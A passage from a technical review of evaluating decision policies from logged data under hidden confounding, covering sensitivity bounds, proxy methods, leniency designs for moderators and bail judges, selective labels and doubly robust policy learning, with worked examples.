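| 2 | 0.476 to 0.726 | 0.775 to 0.888 |
| 3 | 0.423 to 0.757 | 0.700 to 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.381 to 0.781 | 0.550 to 0.910 |
| 9 | 0.353 to 0.797 | 0.472 to 0.917 |

The threshold of 2.43 is the least confounding that could undo the ranking. It is far below the true value of 9 because it assumes hidden information that predicts death perfectly. Severity predicts death only roughly, so doctors have to respond to it more strongly to create the same bias. An analyst cannot tell from the log that the actual confounding is well above the threshold. One who chose $\Gamma=2$ and used the sharp bounds would wrongly conclude that treating no one is certainly better. Using the looser bounds would have avoided this mistake, but only by luck, because they happen to overlap at that value.

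For rewards on a continuous scale, the sharp lower bound for action $a$ in context $x$ gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Let $q$ be the value that separates the worst $1/(1+\Gamma)$ of the logged rewards for that action from the rest. The lowest possible mean reward is

$$\big(p+\Gamma(1-p)\big)\,\mathbb E\big[r\,\mathbf 1\{r\le q\}\mid x,a\big]+\Big(p+\frac{1-p}{\Gamma}\Big)\,\mathbb E\big[r\,\mathbf 1\{r>q\}\mid x,a\big].$$

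The upper bound does the same for the best outcomes. If many records share the value $q$, as happens when the outcome is only whether a patient lives or dies, the analyst has to divide them between the two weights. Averaging over contexts and the target policy's choices gives the bound on that policy's value.

Hess and colleagues also derived an estimator for this bound. Like the doubly robust estimator, it tolerates small errors in the fitted models. Under standard conditions, no comparable estimator has a lower variance in large samples.

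### Choosing a policy when the estimates are intervals

A hospital that has only intervals still has to choose a treatment policy. Kallus and Zhou compare each candidate policy with a baseline, such as current practice, and choose the one with the smallest worst-case loss relative to it. Like the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues, theirs keeps the baseline unless another policy is better in the worst case, which here means under every permitted set of weights. If Γ is large enough, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error.

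The result depends on the baseline policy. Suppose a second hospital treats all such patients and uses the first hospital's log. At $\Gamma=1.5$, the method would recommend stopping treatment, which would lower survival by 12.5 percentage points. Above $\Gamma=1.8$, it would recommend no change. For a third hospital that treats no one, it would recommend no change at any value of $\Gamma$. That advice would do no harm, but patients would miss the benefit of treatment.

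Kallus and Zhou tested the method by learning policies from data on 48,458 women in the observational part of the hormone study and evaluating those policies on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was partly artificial because it combined systolic blood pressure with a bonus for treatment, which represented relief from menopausal symptoms. They repeated the test with bonuses of different sizes.

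With a moderate bonus, treatment was worthwhile for some women and not for others. Standard methods, which assume that nothing is hidden, produced policies that did worse in the trial than treating no one. The robust method did better than treating no one at moderate values of Γ, and tended to pick younger women for treatment. With a small bonus, it mostly treated no one, which was probably right. With a large bonus, it was too cautious and did worse than the standard method. An analyst with only the observational data would not know which situation applied.

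Hess and colleagues mainly pursue a different goal, which is to find the policy with the best worst-case value. In their simulations with strong confounding (a true Γ of 8, which both robust methods were given), their method improved on a random policy by 0.66, compared with 0.22 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.07 for methods that ignored confounding. With weaker confounding (a true Γ of 2), ignoring it worked best.

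They also used a randomised stroke trial with four treatment options. To create confounding, they discarded 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method found the best policy, while Kallus and Zhou's quickly reverted to its baseline as Γ rose.

But a good worst-case value doesn't guarantee an improvement on current practice. In the severity example, the lowest possible survival is 0.472 for treating no one and 0.353 for treating everyone, even at the correct Γ of 9. A hospital that maximised worst-case survival would therefore stop treating its patients, whatever Γ it assumed. Hess and colleagues also offer a comparison with a baseline, but it bounds the two policies separately. At $\Gamma=2$, it would allow for a difference of 25 percentage points even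 if both policies were to treat everyone. Kallus and Zhou's comparison is more suitable for a hospital that mainly wants to avoid making things worse.

### How could anyone justify a value of Γ?

One way to choose Γ is to compare the hidden factor with recorded ones. The analyst removes a variable from the propensity model, refits it and measures how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone study, removing a variable usually changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although the most predictive variables, such as age, had larger effects. Someone who believes that no hidden factor matters as much as age could defend a Γ of about 1.2.

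This argument is weak when the hidden factor is the main reason for the decision. Suppose the severity log included the patient's pulse, which is fast in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Doctors would then treat 74% of patients with a fast pulse and 26% of the others, so removing pulse from the model changes the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 2.8. Severity has a much larger effect, lowering those odds by a factor of about 26 for a mild patient with a fast pulse.

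An analyst can also report the smallest Γ that would overturn the conclusion and let readers judge whether that much confounding is plausible. Hess and colleagues describe this as a common strategy. It works best when someone translates the number into clinical terms. For a chart with a propensity of 0.5, a Γ of 2.43 means that doctors would treat as few as 29% or as many as 71% of patients, depending on how they look at the bedside. Doctors can say whether that range sounds right, and at this hospital they would probably say the real difference is larger.

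Kallus and Zhou propose a plot for choosing the Γ used in training. The analyst learns a policy at each of several values, then calculates each policy's worst-case loss if the true Γ were higher or lower. In the hormone study, a policy trained at 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value were between 1.1 and 1.2. One trained at 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and lost little if there was less confounding. The analyst still has to decide which values are plausible. Kallus and Zhou also let the analyst limit the average change in the weights, which narrows the bounds, for cases where hidden information probably affects only a few exceptional patients.

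Outside evidence can rule out values of Γ that are too small. If a randomised trial at the hospital found that 77.5% of treated patients survived, the sharp bounds would be consistent with that result only if Γ were at least 4.3. A trial can't set an upper limit, because any result consistent with a smaller Γ is also consistent with a larger one. The stroke experiment doesn't offer a general method for choosing Γ either, because finding that the best result came at Γ = 24 required the trial's own outcomes.

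### When hidden information affects many decisions

Small amounts of confounding become serious when a patient's treatment involves many decisions. With a propensity of 0.5 and $\Gamma=1.2$, the correct weight for one decision is between 8% below and 10% above the estimate. After 15 decisions, the correct weight for the whole sequence could be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* concludes that if hidden information can influence every decision, one can almost always question the result.

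The paper therefore studies cases where only one decision is confounded. When a patient with sepsis arrives at hospital, a doctor may give or delay antibiotics because of something that isn't in the record, such as signs of undiagnosed heart failure. After that, the team may follow standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. As long as the team does follow them, the analyst needs to apply Γ only to the first decision, and the bounds can be narrow enough to be useful.

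Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, found that the analysis also depends on how long the hidden factor lasts. If the factor is new at each step, like an unexpected disruption to oil supplies when a central bank sets interest rates, the analyst can bound how each action changes the recorded state and work backwards from the last decision, taking the worst case one step at a time. If the factor persists, like an undocumented chronic illness, past actions carry information about it, so the worst case can no longer be calculated separately for each step. For example, if the doctors in the severity example faced the same choice on two days, a patient treated on the first day would have a 90% chance of being severe, and a patient treated on both days would have a 99% chance.

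Bruns-Smith compared bounds for the two situations in four simulated tasks, with confounding only in the first decision. The new policy was better than the old one in all four, and the comparison tested whether the lower bound was enough to prove it.

| Task | Old policy | New policy, assuming no confounding | Lower bound if the factor may persist | Lower bound if the factor is new each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
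| Toy problem | 0.340 | 0.519 | 0.044 | 0.254 |
| Graph | −0.179 | 0.701 | 0.028 | 0.399 |
| Mountain car | −18.19 | −15.69 | −64.50 | −15.96 |
| Grid world | −0.499 | −0.359 | −2.391 | −0.411 |

The bounds for new factors confirm the improvement in three tasks, while the bounds for persistent factors confirm it in one. Part of this gap arises because the two kinds of bounds define Γ differently. When Bruns-Smith used the same value for both, the bounds for persistent factors improved for the toy problem and the graph but remained useless for the other two tasks.

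The bounds can narrow further if an expert who understands the process can also limit the hidden factor's effect on the next state. In two of the four tasks, this extra limit guaranteed an improvement at every tested value of Γ up to 10. Without it, the guarantee failed in all four tasks at a Γ of 6 or less. But most hidden factors in medicine persist, and Bruns-Smith warns that the tighter bounds do not apply there.

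### When only the new system lacks the information

Sometimes the log is complete, but the new system will have less information than the doctors did. For example, a hospital may have recorded severity but want a tool that works before anyone has assessed it. The law may also forbid a tool from using a variable such as income. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for sequences of decisions.

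It is tempting to delete the variables that the tool can't use, but that recreates the original bias. The correct weight leaves them out of the target policy and keeps them in the propensity:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid x_t,u_t)}.$$

If the log includes severity, the weights for treating everyone are 1.11 and 10, and the estimate is the correct 0.775 without any assumption about Γ. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, deleting the variables led to worse policies as confounding grew, and the confidence intervals usually missed those policies' true values. Keeping the variables gave results close to those of a system that had all the information.

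A complete log also lets the hospital calculate what the missing information would be worth. Suppose the treatment's side effects are as bad as a 10-point fall in survival. Treating everyone is then worth $0.775-0.10=0.675$. A tool with access to severity would treat only the severe patients, which is worth $0.75-0.05=0.70$. Recording severity before each decision would therefore gain the equivalent of 2.5 percentage points of survival, which the hospital can compare with the cost of recording it.

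Kim and colleagues did this with a simulator of Alzheimer's disease and withheld six variables from the new policy. Giving the policy the disease subtype raised the average value by 6.05, while each of the other five variables, including a standard cognitive test, changed it by 0.14 or less.

### Using traces of the hidden factor

A hidden factor may leave traces in the log, called *proxies*. In the severity example, suppose the log records whether each patient had a fast pulse on arrival and whether they came by ambulance. Each is true of 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and the two are unrelated among patients of the same severity. Adding them to the context in the usual way reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because they are imperfect guides to severity. The estimates become 0.688 for treating everyone and 0.774 for treating no one, which are still in the wrong order.

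Proxy methods use one trace to work out how the other is related to survival.

| Group | Patients | Fast pulse | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, ambulance | 370 | 78.4% | 60.9% |
| Treated, no ambulance | 130 | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| Untreated, ambulance | 130 | 38.5% | 74.6% |
| Untreated, no ambulance | 370 | 21.6% | 88.6% |

Among treated patients, those who came by ambulance were more often severely ill, so more of them had a fast pulse and fewer survived. Between the two treated groups, survival falls by 0.583 percentage points for each extra percentage point of patients with a fast pulse. Half of all 1,000 patients had a fast pulse. Extending the line through the two treated groups to 50% gives a survival rate of 77.5%, which is the true result of treating everyone. The same calculation for the untreated groups gives 65%, which is also correct.

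In general, the analyst looks for a *bridge function* $h(w,a)$, where $w$ is the pulse and $z$ is the way the patient arrived, that satisfies

$$\mathbb E[r\mid z,a]=\sum_w h(w,a)\,p(w\mid z,a)\quad\text{for every }z.$$

The value of giving everyone action $a$ is then $\sum_w h(w,a)\,p(w)$. For treatment, $h$ is 0.483 for a fast pulse and 1.067 for a normal one. These numbers make the pulse stand in correctly for severity. They aren't survival rates, which can't exceed 1. When the log includes other variables, the analyst solves the equation for each context.

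The method replaces the assumption that nothing is hidden with assumptions about the proxies. The pulse must be read before treatment, because neither the treatment nor the ambulance may affect the reading. Among patients with the same severity and treatment, how they arrived must be unrelated to their pulse or survival. The proxies must also be detailed enough to distinguish every relevant level of the hidden factor, a requirement called *completeness*. Two yes-or-no proxies can handle two levels of severity, but generally not three. If the proxies are only weakly related to severity, the two points on the line are close together and a little noise can change its slope a lot.

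Even a small violation can also make the estimates badly wrong. If care in the ambulance itself raised survival by 5 percentage points, the estimates would be 0.741 for treating everyone and 0.734 for treating no one. The true values would be 0.80 and 0.675, so the estimates would miss almost all of the treatment's benefit. With only two ways of arriving, a straight line always fits the two points exactly, so we could not detect the violation from the data.

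One hospital may not record enough suitable proxies. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine datasets from several places, using proxies where they are available and instruments elsewhere. Instruments are sources of variation in the action that are linked to the outcome only through the action. The method solves equations for bridge functions across the datasets, then picks a policy that does well under every solution the data can't rule out. It requires completeness and knowledge of which relationships are the same everywhere. For example, a fast pulse may have the same connection with severity in two hospitals, while the decision to send an ambulance depends on local rules.

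## Can differences between decision-makers replace the missing probabilities?

Some logs of human decisions have *selective labels*, meaning that they contain the outcome only if the human chose a particular action. For example, a moderator who removes a post never finds out what harm it would have done, and a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a new crime.

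Lending has the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. If the new system rejected someone the loan officers had approved, repayment records showed whether the rejection was justified. If it approved someone the officers had turned down, there was no loan and so no repayment to check. An analyst can therefore use such a log to test a stricter rule, but not a more lenient one.

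Filling the gap with a reward model is risky. Moderators may have removed a post for reasons the log doesn't record, so removed posts are probably more harmful than similar-looking posts that stayed up. The sensitivity model can bound this error, but only for an assumed value of Γ. Differences between moderators offer another approach, because a strict moderator removes some posts that a lenient one would have left up.

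### What could count as a reward in moderation?

One possible reward is −1 if a harmful post stays up, $-c$ if a moderator removes a harmless one, and 0 otherwise, where $c$ is how bad a needless removal is compared with leaving a harmful post up. Complaints from readers can reveal harmful posts that stayed up, but nothing in the log reveals which removals were needless.

The author's later behaviour is another candidate, and it can be observed whether the post is removed or kept. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, studied compliance and other outcomes of removals in ChangeMyView, a debating community on Reddit, using data from its moderators. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) is also about what users do after a removal. But an author may behave better after an unnecessary removal, or no differently after one that spared readers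 a vicious post, so later behaviour does not establish whether a removal was right.

Whichever reward is used, the log covers only flagged posts, because moderators don't review a post unless a user reports it or a filter catches it. Moderators may also choose which posts they review. If the strictest moderator prefers the most offensive threads, a comparison with a colleague will partly reflect the difference between their threads. If a rule requires the removal of every post with a banned word, moderators have no discretion, and the propensity of leaving such a post up is zero.

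### Two reviewers and one queue

Suppose a platform sends each flagged post to one of two reviewers at random. Each reviewer handles 1,000 posts. A post counts as harmful if it causes serious complaints when left up.

| | Left up | Harmful posts left up | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 800 | 120 | 200 |
| Strict reviewer | 600 | 40 | 400 |

Random assignment makes the two sets of posts alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The lenient reviewer left up 200 more posts and had 80 more harmful ones. If the reviewers affect harm only by leaving posts up or removing them, and the lenient one leaves up everything that the strict one would, then 40% of the extra posts were harmful:

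$$\frac{0.12-0.04}{0.80-0.60}=0.40.$$

Of the posts left up, only 11% were harmful. An analyst who assumed that removed posts were like those left up would greatly underestimate the harm from the posts on which the reviewers differ.

This is a *leniency design*. It uses the reviewer's identity as an instrument, and the analyst needs only each reviewer's overall rates, not the propensity for any single post. The averaging argument of Strehl and colleagues also uses differences between policies, but it requires each policy to choose from the recorded context alone. In a leniency design, reviewers can react to anything they notice, because the analyst compares all the posts one reviewer handled with all the posts the other handled. However, the design gives no estimate for posts that both reviewers would remove.

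### Comparing an algorithm with the reviewers

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used differences in leniency to compare algorithms with people. Its method, *contraction*, starts with the most lenient reviewer, whose decisions left the most outcomes to observe. The algorithm takes the 800 posts that reviewer left up, ranks them by predicted harm, and removes the riskiest until the removal rate matches a stricter reviewer's.

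To match the strict reviewer's removal rate, the algorithm removes 200 more posts. If these include 90 of the 120 harmful ones, 30 harmful posts stay up, which is 3% of the original 1,000. This percentage is the *failure rate*. The strict reviewer leaves up the same share of posts but has a failure rate of 4%, so the algorithm looks better.

However, the 3% is the failure rate of the lenient reviewer and the algorithm together. The reviewer removed 200 posts before the algorithm started, and an algorithm working alone might have left some of them up. Suppose it would have kept 50 of those posts and 550 others, and that 25 of the 550 were harmful. Its failure rate could then be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%, depending on how many of the 50 were harmful, which nobody observed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022)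 makes the general point that contraction returns a single value from the range that the data allow.

Contraction also can't test an algorithm that leaves up more than 80% of posts, and it uses only the most lenient reviewer's cases, which may be few.

### Three assumptions, and the one that usually fails

The first assumption is that cases are assigned to decision-makers at random. Courts often come close to this, but only among cases in the same court and period, so researchers adjust for both. In Harris County, a classifier could identify the magistrate from the case details more often than by chance. Assignment is likely to be further from random when moderators choose their own posts from a queue.

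The second is *exclusion*, which means that the decision-maker affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. Exclusion may fail if a judge also sets fees or the terms of probation, or if a moderator warns or bans the author as well as removing the post.

The third is *monotonicity*, which means that the lenient reviewer must leave up every post that the strict one would. The two must therefore rank posts in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for removal. This fails if one reviewer tolerates insults but removes spam and the other does the opposite. Suppose the lenient reviewer would leave up 300 posts that the strict one would remove, 90 of them harmful, and the strict reviewer would leave up 100 that the lenient one would remove, 10 of them harmful. The log would match the table above exactly, so the formula would still give 40%, even though the true rates in the two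 groups are 30% and 10%.

Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, cite evidence against monotonicity from statistical tests and from panels of judges who rule on the same cases. The leniency studies they discuss involve judges, prosecutors, patent examiners, child welfare investigators and doctors. They don't include content moderators among their examples, so a platform would have to check the assumptions itself before using the design.

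### What if judges released everyone?

Kolesár and colleagues avoid monotonicity by asking directly what a new policy would do. Let $p_z$ be the share of judge $z$'s cases that end in release, and let $f_z$ be the share that end in release followed by misconduct. If judges released everyone, the assumption-free bounds put the misconduct rate $F$ between $f_z$, if nobody whom judge $z$ detained would misbehave, and $f_z+1-p_z$, if all of them would. With random assignment, every judge's limits apply to the same population, so

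$$\max_z f_z\;\le\;F\;\le\;\min_z\,(f_z+1-p_z).$$

The lenient reviewer's cases give a range of 12% to 32%, and the strict reviewer's give 4% to 44%. The strict reviewer's range adds nothing because it contains the lenient reviewer's. Whenever monotonicity holds, the most lenient decision-maker provides all the information, because that person releases every case that anyone else releases.

Other decision-makers can help even if monotonicity fails. For example, suppose a careless, lenient reviewer leaves up 800 of 1,000 posts, 200 of them harmful, and a skilled, strict reviewer leaves up 700 of 1,000, only 50 of them harmful. The skilled reviewer leaves up 650 harmless posts and the careless one only 600, so the careless one can't be leaving up everything the skilled one would. The simple formula would imply that 150% of the extra posts are harmful, which is impossible. The two reviewers'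 decisions still limit the share of all posts that are harmful. The careless reviewer's put it between 20% and 40% and the skilled reviewer's between 5% and 35%, so together they put it between 20% and 35%.

The same reasoning extends to other policies, but the ways a group of judges might respond quickly become too numerous to list. Even if the policy never makes a judge stricter, 30 judges have about 200 trillion combinations of responses. Kolesár and colleagues proved that it is enough to consider one judge at a time, provided that no assumptions are made about how the judges' decisions are related. A linear program then gives the bounds, and its size grows only in proportion to the number of judges.

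They applied the method to about 595,000 cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Misconduct meant missing a court hearing or being arrested for a new crime.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released at the time | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| Misconduct among all defendants | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Misconduct among those released | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Misconduct if judges released everyone | 32.3% to 43.5% | 28.1% to 39.2% |
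| Misconduct among the newly released | 30.8% to 67.9% | 31.9% to 79.2% |

These bounds are informative even though they assume only random assignment and exclusion. After allowing for sampling error, they imply that releasing everyone would raise the misconduct rate for black defendants by at least 6.3 percentage points. The estimates can't include any loss of deterrence, because the exclusion assumption rules it out.

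An earlier analysis of the same data fitted curves to the judges' results and extended them to a release rate of 100%. Kolesár and colleagues repeated this with three kinds of curve and got estimates for black defendants ranging from 40.0% to 43.6%. Two of the estimates lie within the bounds and the highest is just above the upper bound, but much of their precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve. The earlier study's main conclusion holds without that assumption. Release rates for black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct differed by between 4.0 and 8.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excludes zero.

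### What if strict judges had to release more people?

A city is less likely to release everyone than to nudge its strict judges toward leniency, so Kolesár and colleagues studied a quota that makes 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. We can learn far less from the data about this quota than about releasing everyone, even though the quota seems like a smaller change.

For example, suppose the platform tells the strict reviewer to leave up 800 posts per 1,000 instead of 600. The new rule doesn't specify which 200 posts to add. They might be posts that neither reviewer would have left up before, so none or all of them could be harmful, and the strict reviewer's harm rate could end up anywhere between 4% and 24%. In New York, the corresponding range for misconduct among the newly released was 0% to 100%, and Kolesár and colleagues proved that monotonicity would not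 have narrowed it. Monotonicity restricts how judges rank defendants now, but the judges could choose the extra people to release in some other way.

A policy of assigning every post to the lenient reviewer would be easier to evaluate. The harm rate would be 12%, as it already is for that reviewer's posts, and this estimate doesn't require the exclusion or monotonicity assumptions. In New York, giving all cases to the most lenient tenth of judges would raise misconduct by an estimated 5.6 percentage points for black defendants and 3.8 for white defendants. A court might not be able to do this, since a tenth of the judges would have to hear every case.

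To learn more about the quota, the analyst has to assume a limit on how much reviewers disagree. Suppose that under the new rule the strict reviewer would remove at most 2.5% of the posts that the lenient one leaves up. Then at least 780 of the 800 posts are the same for both, and the strict reviewer's harm rate is between 10% and 14%. If the limit is 10%, the range is 4% to 20%, nearly as wide as with no limit.

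Kolesár and colleagues based their limits for New York on criminal appeals in São Paulo, where several judges rule on each case. They fitted a model of how closely the judges' impressions of a case agree, then applied it to New York's release rates. This gave limits of 2.5% for black defendants and 2.1% for white defendants. With these limits, the misconduct rate among the newly released would be between 44.9% and 58.0% for black defendants and between 35.7% and 76.9% for white defendants, before allowing for sampling error.

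Those limits seem optimistic. Judges on a panel may influence each other, while a bail judge usually decides alone. Harris County's magistrates agreed on similar defendants only about 55% of the time, though they also differed in their overall release rates. New York's judges may agree more often, but no one can check this from the New York log because each case had only one judge.

A second application, to prosecutors in Massachusetts, shows that the problem also arises without selective labels. The prosecutors decided whether to drop nonviolent misdemeanour cases, and the outcome was a new criminal complaint within two years, which is observed whether or not the case was dropped. Sending all cases to the most lenient tenth of prosecutors would lower the complaint rate by an estimated 1.7 percentage points. A quota could change it by anything from −9.0 to 9.0 points. To rule out an increase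 under the quota with only a limit on disagreement, one would have to assume that the prosecutors agree even more closely than the São Paulo judges. That is hard to believe, because a statistical test rejected monotonicity in three of the nine courts. A looser limit is enough if one also assumes that the effect of dropping a case doesn't vary too much between defendants.

### Bounding an algorithm's accuracy

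Rambachan and colleagues use similar bounds to evaluate algorithms that predict an outcome, such as a credit score. In a given context $x$, let $q_1(x)$ be the rate of bad outcomes among the cases that people accepted, and let $\rho(x)$ be the share they rejected. If $\delta(x)$ is the difference between the rates for rejected and accepted cases, the overall rate is

$$q(x)=q_1(x)+\rho(x)\,\delta(x).$$

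Only $\delta(x)$ is unknown. Suppose moderators remove 40% of posts with a certain kind of link, and 10% of those left up are harmful. If the removed posts are between one and three times as likely to be harmful as those left up, $\delta(x)$ is between 0 and 0.20, and the overall rate is between 10% and 18%. The analyst then can't tell whether an algorithm's prediction of 15% for these posts is too high or too low.

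This approach limits how much the outcomes differ, whereas Γ limits how much hidden information affects the decision. Rambachan and colleagues argue that it is hard to reason about how much hidden information affected past decisions by judges, doctors or managers. If cases reached decision-makers at random, the analyst doesn't have to guess either limit, because each decision-maker's results restrict $\delta(x)$ in the same way as the bounds for releasing everyone.

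The study applied the framework to personal loans at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden information suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The study then calculated how much confounding from this information would make the difference disappear.

Some comparisons between algorithms hold whatever the missing outcomes are. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study algorithms that must be both accurate and fair to two groups. For particular measures of accuracy and fairness, they test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm one of the best available. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

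### Randomising advice instead of cases

An experiment can create differences between decisions without relying on differences between judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the Dane County experiment, which randomised whether judges saw a risk assessment. The paper compares judges alone, judges with the assessment, and the assessment alone. A decision counts as wrong if it released someone who then misbehaved, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have misbehaved if released.

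Researchers can measure how the assessment changes the number of mistakes of the second kind, needless bail, even though they cannot count those mistakes. With random assignment, both groups contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges with the assessment release 20 more of these people per 1,000 cases than judges without it, they must impose needless bail on 20 fewer.

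The same reasoning settles the comparison between the two reviewers. The lenient one left up 680 harmless posts and the strict one 560, so the lenient one made 120 fewer needless removals. Switching from the strict reviewer to the lenient one therefore changes the total loss per 1,000 posts by $80-120c$. The lenient reviewer is better if a needless removal is more than two-thirds as bad as a harmful post left up. D'Amour notes that the calculation needs only the two rates that contraction already uses:

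$$\text{change in loss}=(1+c)\,\Delta f-c\,\Delta p,$$

where $\Delta f$ is the change in the failure rate and $\Delta p$ is the change in the share accepted. For the reviewers, this is $(1+c)\times0.08-c\times0.20=0.08-0.12c$. It doesn't require monotonicity, and it doesn't matter what the reviewers noticed outside the log.

The assessment alone is harder to evaluate because it never made the decisions. The preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gives the counts for 943 cases in which the judge did not see the assessment. The two disagreed in 284. In 195 of these, the assessment recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it, so the outcome showed which was right. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail against the recommendation. The judge could have been right in anywhere from none to all of those 89 cases, depending on how many of the people would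 have misbehaved if released without it. If both kinds of mistake count equally, these 943 cases alone only narrow the difference in error rates to a range about 19 percentage points wide. Combining both arms of the experiment can narrow it further, as combining the careless and skilled reviewers did.

The assessment was usually harsher than the judges, so most disagreements had a visible outcome, which made the comparison more informative. Judges followed the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The assessment alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended bail for more people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse. These results come from interim data, and whether a decision counts as correct depends only on what the person would do if released, not on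 any effect of bail itself.

### When every reviewer makes the same choice

Differences between reviewers can't help with posts that every reviewer removes. Similarly, New Hampshire courts may have no power to release defendants arrested for murder, so their logs may contain no outcomes for these defendants.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using agreement between decision-makers as evidence of the outcome. They first train a model to predict the human's decision. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, they add the case to the training data and treat the human's judgement as the outcome. They can then weight the cases with observed outcomes by inverse propensity.

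They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, the added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because the model rarely predicted a dismissal with such high confidence. On partly artificial data, a model trained only on observed outcomes did very poorly on the confidently dismissed calls, and the added labels corrected this. But the researchers had made those dismissals always right in this dataset, so it could not test whether agreement is a sign of accuracy.

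Agreement among decision-makers is weak evidence that they are right when a written rule requires it. If moderators remove every post with a banned word because they have to, labelling those posts as harmful teaches a model the rule, even if half were jokes or quotations. De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared biases to later work, and their method doesn't correct for hidden information in the cases where people disagree. A platform that wants to know how harmful the banned posts are would have to leave some of them up.

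## How is a better policy learned without exploiting errors in the log?

An estimate of a single policy's value may be too high or too low. When we compare many policies and choose the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is usually too high, because overestimated policies are more likely to be chosen.

Suppose three policies each have a true value of 0.60. The estimates of their values are independent and correct on average, but noisier for policies that differ more from the human's.

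| Policy | Standard error | Estimate from one log | Chance of having the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the human's | 0.02 | 0.61 | 26% |
| Somewhat different | 0.05 | 0.57 | 32% |
| Very different | 0.10 | 0.70 | 42% |

The policy with the noisiest estimate ranks first most often, and the top estimate averages 0.65. With 100 equally good policies, each estimated with a standard error of 0.05, the top estimate would average about 0.73.

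A larger log reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct a propensity model of the wrong form. Suppose a rare drug and the usual treatment both have a mean reward of 0.6 for everyone. Doctors give the drug to 5% of patients, but the model estimates the propensity as 0.04 for women and 0.06 for men. Inverse propensity weighting then values the drug at 0.75 for women and 0.50 for men. These errors mostly cancel for a policy of giving everyone the drug, which is valued at 0.625. But a search over policies that can treat men and women differently will choose to give the drug only to women, because the model underestimates their propensity to receive it, and that policy is valued at 0.68.

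### Learning with doubly robust scores

Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, give each logged case a score that estimates the benefit of treatment. If $a_i$ is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, the score is

$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat r(x_i,1)-\hat r(x_i,0)+\frac{2a_i-1}{\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model correctly predicts a 70% chance of survival with treatment and 60% without, and the propensity of treatment is 0.25. A treated patient who survives has a score of $0.1+4\times0.3=1.3$, and one who dies has a score of $0.1-4\times0.7=-2.7$. The average over treated patients is 0.1, which is the true benefit, but both individual scores are far from it.

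The method chooses the policy that maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(2\pi(x_i)-1\big)\hat\Gamma_i,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is 1 for "treat" and 0 for "don't treat". This is a classification problem in which the sign of each score is the label and its size is the cost of getting that label wrong. A policy that could decide separately for every patient would just fit the noise, so the analyst restricts the search to a class of simpler rules, such as short decision trees.

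*Regret* is the gap in true value between the best policy in the class and the chosen one. Athey and Wager proved that, in large samples, the expected regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,S^*}{n}},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor that is usually 1. Here $S^*$ measures the noise in the scores, and $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of patients that its rules can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. For a rule that treats everyone above some risk score, $d$ is 1, because no threshold can treat the lower-scoring of two patients and not the other.

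The guarantee requires strict overlap and either no unmeasured confounder or a valid instrument. It also requires cross-fitting, and the product of the errors in the two fitted models must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, much as in evaluation. The class of policies can't become complex too quickly as the log grows. The computer must also find the exact maximum, which can be difficult.

Plain weighting has a weaker regret guarantee when propensities must be estimated. With known propensities, its regret shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many records. With estimated ones, the guarantee depends on how quickly the propensity model improves. If that model's error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, halving the regret bound takes 16 times as many records. Doubly robust scores restore the faster rate if the reward model is good enough. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review,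 describes this as the main contribution of Athey and Wager's work.

Low regret doesn't guarantee an improvement on the doctors, because regret is measured only against other rules in the class, and doctors may draw distinctions that none of those rules can capture.

### When the sickest patients drop out of the estimate

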